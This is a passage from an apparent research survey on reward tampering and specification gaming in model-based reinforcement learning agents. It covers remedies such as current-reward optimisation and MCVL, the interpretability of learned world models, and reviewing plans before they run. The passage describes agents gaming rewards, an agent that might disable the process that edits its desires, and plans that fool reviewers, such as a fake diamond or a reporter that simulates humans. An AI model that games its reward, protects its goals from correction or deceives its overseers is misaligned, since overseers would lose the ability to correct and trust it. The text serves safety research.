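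Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, make the same point about agents that learn from a reward at every step, with or without a world model. Their remedy, current-reward optimisation, requires query access, which means the agent can find out what reward the current reward function would give for any imagined state. They believe most model-based algorithms could adopt this remedy fairly easily, but model-free algorithms may be harder to convert.

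The paper's experiment nevertheless used a model-free current-reward agent. The agent had one value function that estimated future rocks in the goal area and another that estimated future diamonds, and it maximised whichever one the current reward settings selected. The grid contained more rocks than diamonds, and pushing a word changed which of them earned reward. A standard agent soon learned to change the rule and collected more reward. The current-reward agent left the rule alone and did much better at gathering diamonds.

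This defence therefore does not strictly require a world model. The model-free version worked because the designers knew in advance that the goal could only concern rocks or diamonds, and could train a value function for each. An agent with a world model and query access could apply a new reward function to imagined states without first training another value function, although a planner with a short horizon might still need one.

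### Screening experience before learning from it

Current-reward optimisation constrains how an agent plans, but an agent can also acquire a bad goal by learning from a corrupted reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the same principle to learning. Its method, MCVL, checks whether what the agent would learn from an experience is acceptable under its current goal.

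MCVL works with model-free learners that keep a store of past experience. When a new reward differs noticeably from what a learned reward model predicted, the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains one copy on the existing store and the other on the store plus the new experience, for the same number of steps. It then runs both policies in simulation and scores them with the agent's current reward model and value function. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience and resets the environment.

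One of the test grids rewards the agent for moving a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points. A copy trained with those points learns to keep collecting them, which moves the box down. The current reward model was trained on a version of the grid without the spurious points, so it gives this policy a low score and MCVL rejects the experience. In a variant where collecting the 5 points doesn't interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepts the experience.

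Opryshko and colleagues compared MCVL with the ordinary learners in four grids and on three simulated robots, with ten runs per task. The ordinary learners gamed the reward, while MCVL did about as well on the intended measure as agents trained on the true reward. In their version of rocks and diamonds, where a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10, MCVL kept collecting diamonds. They also checked whether penalising departures from a safe policy could have worked there. No penalty strength ranked the intended policy above both the gaming policy and the safe policy in any of the ten runs.

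But much of the protection came from the reward model that the agent learned before it encountered a loophole. When the researchers froze that model and removed the screening, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Performance collapsed without the screening in a grid where the agent should avoid a punishment cell even when its supervisor is absent. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model and raised its predicted return far above what it could achieve.

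MCVL also needs early data that contain no gaming. Without such data, it gamed the box task as much as the ordinary learner did, but 300 training steps in the loophole-free grid were enough for all ten runs to avoid gaming. Screening became less reliable when the environment differed from the early data. Showing ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change, made the reward model's predictions much worse.

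The theory is a reason for similar caution. If the scores are always within ε of the true return, MCVL will reject any experience that lowers the true return by more than 2ε. In most of the grids, scoring runs for 30 steps with a discount factor of 0.95. A reward model that was wrong by 0.05 at every step could then shift a score by about 0.8 points, even with perfect dynamics and no error in the value function. The guarantee would then cover only experiences that lower the true return by more than about 1.6 points. Opryshko and colleagues expect MCVL to do better in practice because the errors in the two scores partly cancel.

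There is less evidence about learned world models. The scoring runs used the environment's true dynamics in every task except an extra test on the box grid, where a model learned from 50 episodes of random play worked just as well. In the tomato garden, MCVL prevented gaming only when the researchers supplied a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes regardless of the bucket. As with the delusion box, a goal defined on a model prevents gaming only if the model tracks the real state of the environment.

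Opryshko and colleagues say that MCVL would probably not have stopped the CoastRunners agent. If the reward model has already learned to reward hitting targets, it will give a higher score to a policy that hits them more often. Screening made training on the simulated robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

### What a model-based agent comes to want

The designs of Everitt and colleagues assume that designers can install a reward function and have the agent pursue it. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questions this for agents that learn their goals. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes an agent with a learned world model, a learned reward predictor and a learned value function. These are separate objects in the code, so a programmer can find each one in memory. But the agent can't use the true reward function to evaluate imagined futures. It can only learn about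 reward from experience.

Byrnes splits such a system into a planner that acts on its desires and a simple process that keeps editing them. If the planner rates an outcome at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the process lowers the desirability of whatever the planner was considering at the time. It does this without any understanding of the world or of what the desires mean, so it may raise or lower the desirability of the wrong thing. Over time, the desires become complicated and can conflict, so whether a plan seems attractive may depend on how the agent thinks about it.

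The agent therefore needn't want reward itself. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts a certain feeling, and later learns that particular brain signals predict it too. By then the desire for candy already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no surprise to prompt an edit, and the child doesn't automatically come to want the brain signals. Credit also tends to go to events just before the reward rather than to the reward signal itself. Byrnes expects that an agent might acquire some desire for reward, but that it would probably compete with other desires.

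Byrnes's conclusion resembles Turner's argument about rewards an agent has never received, but concerns agents that plan with a world model. In a reply, one reader agreed that reinforcement learning agents don't necessarily plan to maximise reward, but noted that the usual analysis can still apply to planners designed to maximise it. That reconciles Byrnes with Ring and Orseau, whose agent is explicitly designed to maximise reward. According to another reply, the considerations are much the same for model-free agents, which suggests that having a world model may affect an agent's goals less than expected.

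Byrnes also expects a capable agent to protect its desires. He wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed, for example, but he would strongly object to anything that made him stop loving his children. An agent that understands how the editing process works may try to disable it, much as the rock-gathering agent avoids the user. Byrnes hopes that designers could make the agent value the editing itself. One way would be to find the concept of continued editing in the agent's world model and mark it as highly desirable, but this requires tools that can locate that concept.

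He returned to the subject in 2025. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that researchers have clarified the problem but have no good solution, and that they think too narrowly about what a reward function can be. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, examines human social instincts for clues, because these seem to produce people who aren't ruthless in pursuing their goals. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a revision of his longer series, makes reward function design a research priority in its conclusion, according to an automatically generated summary.

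### Whether a separate goal is readable

When the goal is a separate object, people at least know where to look for it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the goal is one formula with two settings, and a reader can see before the agent moves that the settings are the wrong way round. The formula is readable because "rock", "diamond" and "goal area" already have names. In a learned world model, the state may be a list of several thousand unlabelled numbers. A goal defined on those numbers would be just as short, but a reader who didn't know what each number stood for couldn't understand it. Byrnes, in a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, lists finding the numbers that correspond to a human, or to human values, as an open problem.

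A learned goal is even harder to interpret, and it may be spread across several parts of the agent. With DreamerV3's discount factor and steady reward, the 16 imagined steps account for only about 5 percent of the return, and the value function estimates the other 95 percent. A developer who examined only the reward predictor could therefore miss most of what influences the policy, including an overestimate of the lagoon's value.

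Separation still lets developers test the reward predictor and the value function on a range of situations, for instance by comparing the scores for a garden of watered tomatoes and a view from inside the bucket. They can also replace a written reward function without retraining the dynamics model. The tests can reveal particular mistakes, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to try, and a planner may find others.

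Byrnes suggests making more of the goal readable by replacing the agent's single opaque value function with perhaps dozens of separately learned assessments, such as whether a plan will lead to eating a lot of food. A simple formula would combine them, and people could change its weights immediately, just as hunger makes food more attractive. He says he has no detailed plan for which assessments to use or how to train them.

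The model-free agent that estimated rocks and diamonds separately already had a small version of this design. It had no world model, but a person could see which quantity it was maximising because the designers had named each part of the goal and trained it separately. But the names are only as reliable as that training. A value function called "diamonds" that learned from camera images would also count fake diamonds taped to the lens.

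## Whether people can read a learned world model

A separate world model, like a separate goal, gives people something to examine. This assumes that people can query the model, by giving it a situation and some actions and recording its prediction, and that they can understand the prediction.

The first claim holds for any explicit world model. A developer can give MuZero's dynamics network a position and five moves and record the rewards and values it predicts. The researchers who studied the Sokoban agent, by contrast, first had to find a model inside a larger network. The second claim depends on what the designers trained the model to predict. Suppose a boat's model predicts that the boat will stop at a harbour wall.

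| Kind of model | Form of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Program | A line of code that sets the boat's speed to zero when it touches a wall |
| Image predictor | A picture of the boat resting against the wall |
| Latent model with a decoder | A list of numbers, and a picture that another network draws from them |
| Latent model without a decoder | A list of numbers from which researchers may be able to recover the boat's position |
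| Value-equivalent model | A list of numbers that gives the right reward, value and next move |

### World models written as programs

A language model can write a world model as ordinary code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, points out that people can then inspect, rerun and check the code separately from the language model that wrote it. Some systems use two levels of description, as in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), which combines abstract rules for planning the broad steps with Python functions that predict the details.

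Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, modelled the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge with many short Python programs, each covering one regularity. One program might make the player die on touching a skull, and another might set the player's horizontal speed to −2 when the action is "left". The full model multiplies their predictions together:

probability of the next state ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

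Here p₁ is the probability that the first program gives to that state, and θ₁ is a weight fitted to recorded play. The system started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. In Montezuma's Revenge the demonstration earned no reward, yet the agent reached a key worth 100 points by planning. PPO failed to reach the key in 20 million steps.

Each program is easy to read, but the whole model can exceed 4,000 lines. When two programs conflict, a reader also needs the weights to work out which one prevails. The readable names come from people, because the list of skulls, ladders and platforms comes from a separate object detector that the researchers had to adjust by hand for each game.

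A world model written as code can match its environment exactly, which a neural network seldom does. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 with a verified program, the same as with the true environment. A simple rule without lookahead scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted the next states directly, the planner scored 0. Some of its replies were not valid states, so that score reflects formatting errors as well as false predictions.

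But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a board game with a tiebreak based on the pieces each side has left. The tiebreak decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without this rule matched every transition in its random test games and was more than 98 percent accurate on the positions its planner visited. Yet the planner won only 40.4 percent of its games, while a planner using the true rules won 49.5 percent.

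Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the danger:

expected loss = cost of the missing rule × (1 − q)^N

If a random game has a 2.5 percent chance of triggering the rule, 100 random test games miss it about 8 percent of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, even 2,000 test games miss it 82 percent of the time. Showing the language model more example moves didn't lead it to add the missing rule. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built by hand, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

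A person could notice that the code has no tiebreak only if they already knew the board game, because the code would match the incomplete rulebook. Some loopholes, such as the Riverraid bug that held the plane still, involve rare events, so a readable program can pass its tests and still omit the event that matters most.

### Pictures and the numbers behind them

People don't need to know code to spot mistakes in a world model's images. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that Diamond, a neural world model that predicts game images, can show the player walking through a wall or teleporting, even after training on almost 100 hours of play. The people who explored the humanoid robot's world model in virtual reality also relied on spotting mistakes by eye.

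However, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the realism of a generated video is only weakly related to its physical correctness.

DreamerV3 predicts latent states, and a decoder draws pictures from them, but its policy acts on the latent states, not the pictures. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) distinguishes between information that researchers can decode from a latent state and information that changes the model's later predictions when they alter it. A picture is evidence that researchers can decode the information it shows, but not that the model's later predictions depend on that information.

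Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that people can sometimes read the state from a model that predicts transitions wrongly. They planned with a perfect simulator of CartPole, in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, then added noise to the simulator's transitions. A probe could still read the exact state from the model's representation, but the planner's reward fell. The probe tested only whether each state could be read, so it could not detect errors in how one state led to the next.

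To test the transitions, they ran a world model forward on recorded actions and compared the latent states it predicted with those it encoded from what really happened. A perfect model would score 100 percent. The table shows two agents on CartPole, each given one camera frame and the true velocities at the start.

| Agent | Match after 10 steps | Match after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
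| TD-MPC2 | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as it did when it received the exact state throughout (878), although its predictions after 30 steps were nearly useless. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks may make up for the errors. High reward is therefore poor evidence that a model's rollouts are worth reading. LeWM learns to predict without reward and has no policy or value network, so it depends on planning, and a full swing takes longer than 30 steps.

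Across three deliberately simple control tasks, probes usually recovered positions well but velocities less accurately, especially when the models learned from images. A single decoded frame shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so a person checking frames one at a time could miss the quantity that the model represents worst. The researchers present their results as counterexamples, not as a finding about all latent models.

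### Latent states without a picture

Some models never learn to reconstruct images. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, learns by predicting latent representations of hidden parts of a video. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that researchers therefore can't check such a model visually, as they can with image-generating models, and have to use probes instead.

Joseph and colleagues probed the video models V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 layer by layer. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, a probe's accuracy at telling possible from impossible events rose from near chance to between 85 and 95 percent. Probes could read the speed of a moving ball from the early layers, but they could read its direction only from about the same depth at which they could identify impossible events.

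The networks did not store these quantities as a physics engine would. Direction was spread over dozens of dimensions, and changing it required coordinated changes to many of them. The features that encoded direction also barely overlapped with those that separated possible from impossible events, so a reader could not assume that the network used the same representation of direction for every task. These models processed videos without controlling anything, so the findings may not carry over fully to a model that an agent plans with.

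*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) notes that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a latent state corresponds to the physical state. *world2vec* (2026) tries to build in that correspondence. It learns equations of motion for the latent state in a form that can let researchers read out the environment's dynamics, if the method's statistical assumptions hold.

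### Why MuZero's states need not match anything

MuZero's learned model is among the hardest to read, because its latent states only have to support predictions of reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can in effect invent any internal rules that lead to accurate planning.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can still be good enough to plan with. Many planning methods repeat a calculation called the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state s from the states that may follow it:

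updated value of s = average of [r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

The average is over the actions a that a policy might take and the next states s′ that the model predicts, and v is the current estimate of those states' value. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they always produce the same updates.

Suppose a corridor leads to a red room, but a model predicts a blue one. If both rooms are worth 5 points, the corridor gives no reward and γ is 0.9, the corridor's value is 4.5 whichever room it leads to, so the model's error doesn't affect anything the planner uses. If we add a second value function, under which the red room is worth 5 and the blue room 1, the real corridor has a value of 4.5 but the model gives it 0.9. The model is then no longer equivalent to the real corridor.

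Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one remains. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, 360 numbers determine the transitions. With enough policies to cover every action, five independent value functions leave at most 200 of those numbers undetermined, and ten determine them all.

In this theory, the model still uses the environment's real states. MuZero also learns its states, so its latent state need not represent a room. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) treats this freedom as an advantage, because a model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the task.

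The same freedom is a serious drawback for anyone looking for specification gaming. A value-equivalent model of CoastRunners could predict the score perfectly while omitting the laps, and also the fire if it didn't affect the boat's future points. The facts that would show a person that the reward is wrong often don't affect the reward, and this kind of training does nothing to make the model keep them. This conclusion follows from the definition of value equivalence, and none of the MuZero studies described here tested it with a deliberately flawed reward. MuZero may keep more than the minimum, since Grimm and colleagues note that it trains on many policies and functions.

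### What researchers found inside MuZero

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They gave it a latent state of only four numbers and plotted the results in three dimensions. The plot largely recovered the car's position and velocity, which MuZero had never learned to predict, but it was warped so that states of similar value lay close together.

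For one successful run, they also compared the states encoded from each real observation with the states the model imagined when given only the first observation. The imagined states were in a completely different region from the encoded ones. Someone who had learned to interpret the encoded states could therefore misread the imagined ones, which make up a plan.

People can test a model without reading it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards that MuZero predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones, even when the agent followed its own policy. They were larger for sequences that the policy was unlikely to choose.

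He et al. then removed the policy's suggestions from the search and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the suggestions, the search stayed closer to actions whose results the model predicted accurately. This also weakens the case that MuZero would predict a loophole far from its usual play, since its predictions are least reliable there.

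In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero to view its latent states. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions and stayed clear for several imagined moves. The decoded Atari images were worse, with the ball missing from Breakout and the ghosts blurred in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent still averaged 359 points in Breakout, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball in some way, so a model may represent an object that the decoded image leaves out.

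They also decoded a search tree from Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row. Some branches placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after a player had already won. The decoded boards became blurry in these impossible positions, which could be a useful warning to a reader. MuZero's value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, which helps explain why the impossible branches did little harm.

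Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of MuZero, which pushed the latent states to hold enough information to draw the screen. The latent states of an ordinary MuZero may hold less. But the decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength, and *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) likewise found that training MuZero to predict observations made the model slightly more accurate without changing MuZero's behaviour much. Designers may therefore be able to make a model partly readable without losing much performance.

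### Repairing a model by judging its rollouts

If people can see that a rollout is impossible, their judgements could also help correct the model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing a person two imagined rollouts and asking which is more realistic. The answers retrain the dynamics model directly, whereas preference training normally adjusts a reward model. If the model gives rollout A a probability of p(A), its predicted chance that the person will choose A over B is

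p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

Suppose a maze model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the agent passing through a wall and 0.3 to the agent stopping there. Under the formula, the person has a one-in-three chance of choosing the outcome where the agent stops. If the person does choose it, training makes stopping more probable relative to passing through.

The wording of the question can change which rollout people prefer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare a rollout that reaches the goal in seven steps with one that gets there in three by clipping through a wall. They warn that people asked which rollout does the task better may choose the shorter one, which would reinforce the exploit. The same people may choose the longer one if asked which is more realistic.

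RENEW uses an ensemble of three networks and collects preference labels mostly on situations where their predictions disagree. In the main test, each network first learned from 500 recorded transitions in a maze. The table shows the share of transitions the model predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 preference labels.

| Maze | Before | Labels from random situations | Labels chosen by RENEW |
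|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, 100,000 preference labels from random situations made the model worse, while the same number chosen by RENEW reduced its error by about a third. RENEW's advantage was less consistent in two tasks with continuous motion, where random selection worked better in the setting that gave the lowest errors. Training a model from scratch on preferences took about a million labels to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions, though in one sliding-tile puzzle the preference-trained model did far better.

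A program called the synthetic oracle, rather than a person, supplied all of these labels. It compared each imagined transition with the true one and always preferred the closer. The experiments therefore show the effect of perfect labels, on the assumption that people could provide something similar. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations as evidence that people reliably judge physical violations in generated videos. But the oracle could also rank two wrong predictions by how wrong they were, which is harder than noticing a violation such as a person walking through a wall.

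The experiments also didn't run a planner in the repaired mazes, so they measured accuracy but not exploitation. If errors occurred at random, 97.2 percent accuracy would make a ten-step rollout entirely correct about 75 percent of the time, up from 27 percent before the repair. But a planner doesn't choose actions at random, and it could still favor ones that exploit the remaining errors. An error shared by all three networks would cause no disagreement, so RENEW would be unlikely to query it.

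Human judgement should work best on gross errors in visible rollouts, such as a box that teleports or a player who passes through a wall. A slightly wrong velocity is much harder to spot. In the tasks with continuous motion, the two predictions in a pair were often nearly the same, so even the oracle had little basis for choosing between them. A MuZero without a decoder would produce no images for people to judge.

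Judgements of realism also cannot correct a reward. A boat can circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets without breaking any law of physics, so a person asked only whether the rollout was realistic should approve it.

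## Whether reviewing plans before they run prevents gaming

The developers of an agent that plans with a world model could show each plan to a reviewer, either a person or a program, and let the agent carry out only the plans that pass. For example, a person who is asked whether the boat is racing, rather than whether its laps look realistic, should reject a plan to circle the lagoon. In the best case, review would stop gaming before it ever happened.

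The argument for review has five premises:

1. The agent produces a plan that a reviewer can see before it runs.
2. The world model correctly predicts what the plan will do.
3. The reviewer can recognise gaming in that prediction.
4. The plan on display is the one that drives the agent's behaviour.
5. Selecting plans for approval doesn't favour plans that merely look good.

### Which agents have a plan to show

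*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed an early form of plan review called model lookahead. Designers usually reward an agent for its current state, but with model lookahead they would reward it for the states its model predicts the plan will reach. They can't penalise an agent once it has replaced its reward function, because the new function determines its reward, but they can penalise it while it is still planning the change. The paper compares this to a person who doesn't want to become addicted to a drug, even though they would probably enjoy it once they were taking it.

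Model lookahead resembles current-reward optimisation with an explicit penalty added. The penalty works only if some program can recognise a predicted state in which the agent has replaced its reward function. Amodei and colleagues suggested model lookahead but didn't test it.

AI researcher Yann LeCun (2023) presented a planner that checks every plan automatically. A world model predicts future states, a cost module computes the agent's "discomfort" in those states, and an actor searches for the best sequence of actions. According to the forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, every module is a trained neural network except the actor and the intrinsic cost, which is one part of the cost module. Because the intrinsic cost is fixed, designers could use it as a guardrail, for instance by having it assign a very high cost to any plan that would bring a robot's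 arm too close to a person.

Training couldn't weaken a fixed guardrail, but the guardrail would still depend on a trained world model. If the model failed to predict that a person would walk into the room, the plan's cost would stay low. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that each module can pass gradient information back to earlier ones. A planner could use these gradients to find lower-cost plans efficiently, including plans whose cost is low only because the world model or the cost function is wrong.

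A policy trained in imagination, like DreamerV3's, produces no plan to review, so developers would have to run it inside the world model and review the rollout. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, point out that this requires a model that stays coherent for a whole episode and closely matches the real environment, and their own models did neither. Even an accurate rollout would show only one way an episode might go, and the policy could act differently if the real episode went another way.

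### Reviewing imagined behaviour in advance

People are also too slow to review every plan of a fast agent. Rahtz and colleagues used a planner that simulated 128 action sequences of 100 steps, chose the one with the highest predicted return, carried out its first 50 actions and then planned again. An episode of 900 steps lasted about 15 seconds and involved 18 plans. People took about 90 seconds to judge a 50-step clip from the world model, so reviewing just the 50 steps carried out from each plan would take about 27 minutes per episode.

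*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that collects human judgements before the agent acts. A world model first learns from recorded behaviour. A program then generates imagined rollouts, a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward model, which then scores the agent's plans.

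The program looks for four kinds of rollout: those the reward model rates highest, those it rates lowest, those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, and those least like anything the user has already labelled. The highest-rated rollouts are meant to expose gaming. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, a search for high reward should find that behaviour while it is still imaginary. For each kind, the program maximises

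J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here τ is a rollout, J measures how well it fits the kind the program searches for, p is the probability the world model assigns to it, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. With a low λ, the program can query the user about situations that would never arise in training, but the user may not understand them. ReQueST worked best in a car-racing game when every rollout had to follow the learned dynamics, but in a simpler navigation task it worked best without that restriction.

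ReQueST corrected an exploitable reward model in a navigation task where the agent had to reach a goal area and avoid a trap. In the reward model's first examples, the good states were above and to the right of the neutral ones, so it rated positions beyond the goal highly. ReQueST found these positions and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error. The final agent never entered the trap, while agents whose reward models had learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75 percent of the time.

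This was an easy test of plan review because a program simulated the user, the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand, and each query showed a single step to a new position. The search for highly rated rollouts may not have been essential, because removing those queries didn't reduce the reward model's accuracy in this task, whereas removing the queries about disagreement did.

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people and a learned video model of a 3D game in which the agent ate apples. Contractors spent 160 hours carefully exploring the game to provide training data, then 10 hours judging clips the model generated. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of a platform. A model-free agent, R2D2, learned to eat all three apples but fell more than 900 times in training. The ReQueST agent ate two on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them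 by contractors recording the data.

Another version allowed reward tampering, because the distance between two blocks set the reward that the game sent to the agent. R2D2 pushed the blocks as far apart as possible and barely did the task, while the ReQueST agent collected apples. However, R2D2 received the reward that the blocks controlled, whereas the ReQueST agent's reward came from a model trained on human judgements that marked any approach to a block as bad. A model-free agent with that reward model might have left the blocks alone too.

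### Gaming the part that nobody reviewed

The ReQueST agent gamed one part of its objective. The contractors had rated how close the agent was to an apple, so the agent could have scored well by standing beside one forever. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. They expected this to happen when the agent ate an apple and the apple disappeared. But the agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, then turning back and doing it again.

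This is one of the few clear cases of a planner with a learned world model gaming its reward, and it closely resembles the boat's laps of the lagoon. The earlier review was unlikely to catch it because the program that chose clips for people to judge searched for high and low scores from the reward model without including the bonus. To find gaming this way, developers need to generate the clips with the same objective the agent will use.

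The explicit planner did make other failures easier to diagnose. When the agent turned away from a visible apple, Rahtz and colleagues examined the rollouts it had considered and rejected. In some of them the agent went to the apple, so the planner had found the right behaviour but the reward model had failed to respond to the apple. A policy that outputs only its next action would not have left this record.

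### What the displayed plan leaves out

A reviewer can approve a harmless plan that the agent then abandons. Many planners replan after every action, so most of what the reviewer approved may never happen. Developers could require the agent to finish each approved plan, but then it could not correct the plan along the way.

The reward that makes a plan attractive may also come after the last step the reviewer can see, as most of the return does in DreamerV3. Suppose a boat's planner looks 16 steps ahead, as DreamerV3 does, and compares two plans that both begin with a left turn past a harbour wall. After the sixteenth step, one continues along the course and the other enters the lagoon. The reviewer would see almost identical rollouts, because the difference is in the value estimates.

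The planner used by Rahtz and colleagues had no value function and ignored everything after 100 steps, so its rollouts contained every reward it counted. Developers of other agents could extend a rollout for the reviewer by running the agent's policy for longer in the world model. The reviewer might then see the boat reach the lagoon, but prediction errors would have more time to build up.

### A diamond that only appears to be safe

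Reviewers can be wrong even when the prediction is perfect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its world model predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns their ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video.

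A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake produces a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so a careful reviewer would approve it. A more accurate model of the camera wouldn't help, because the predicted video is already correct. Similarly, in the tomato garden, a reviewer who saw only the agent's predicted view from inside the bucket would approve the plan, but one who saw the whole grid would notice where the agent was standing.

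One response is to add cameras, including cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI system.

They prefer to get the missing fact from the world model. To predict what a disabled camera will show, the model must somehow represent the tampering. Developers could add a second output, a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Like a belief-based reward, this requires interpreting the model's internal state.

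The reporter can learn only from cases where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator puts what the model represents into human terms, and a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
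| A complicated plan replaces it with a perfect fake | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two rows can appear in reliable training data, so training might produce either reporter. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes. Training could therefore produce a human simulator, though this isn't evidence that it usually does. The Alignment Research Center's later article *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* continues the search for a way to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay.

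Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that ReQueST has a similar limit. It assumes that people can recognise unsafe states, but future systems might tamper in ways that people can't recognise.

### Checking a plan by proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more formal reviewer. A safety specification describes mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, and a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to. If the specification required the boat to make net progress round the course every 30 seconds, the verifier would reject any plan to stay in the lagoon.

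Anyone who could write that rule could also have put it in the reward. A separate specification helps most when ruling out unacceptable outcomes is easier than scoring every outcome correctly. Engineers already write such specifications for some narrow tasks, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a machine within a safe region. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to specify that a chatbot should never give harmful advice.

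The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from Level 0, where there is no model, to Level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. Most neural world models are trained black-box simulators, which are at Level 1. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects.

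They give a simple formula for allowing for errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, the guarantee is about 90 percent for 100 steps but 37 percent for 1,000. A 99 percent guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000. The bound on ε also has to hold for the plans the agent actually chooses, and the optimiser's curse makes errors more likely in those.

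Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in response to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model this accurately. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, for example, the model can list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier can check the plan against all of them. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

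Their other reply is that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But people might still be unable to audit such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in some models.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic version of it, which a verifier can check as the agents learn. It cites learned models whose abstraction error researchers can measure as evidence that this is feasible. The paper describes a research vision, not a finished system. A proof also can't reveal an event the model omits, as happened with the board-game program that lacked a tiebreak rule.

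### A reviewer without goals

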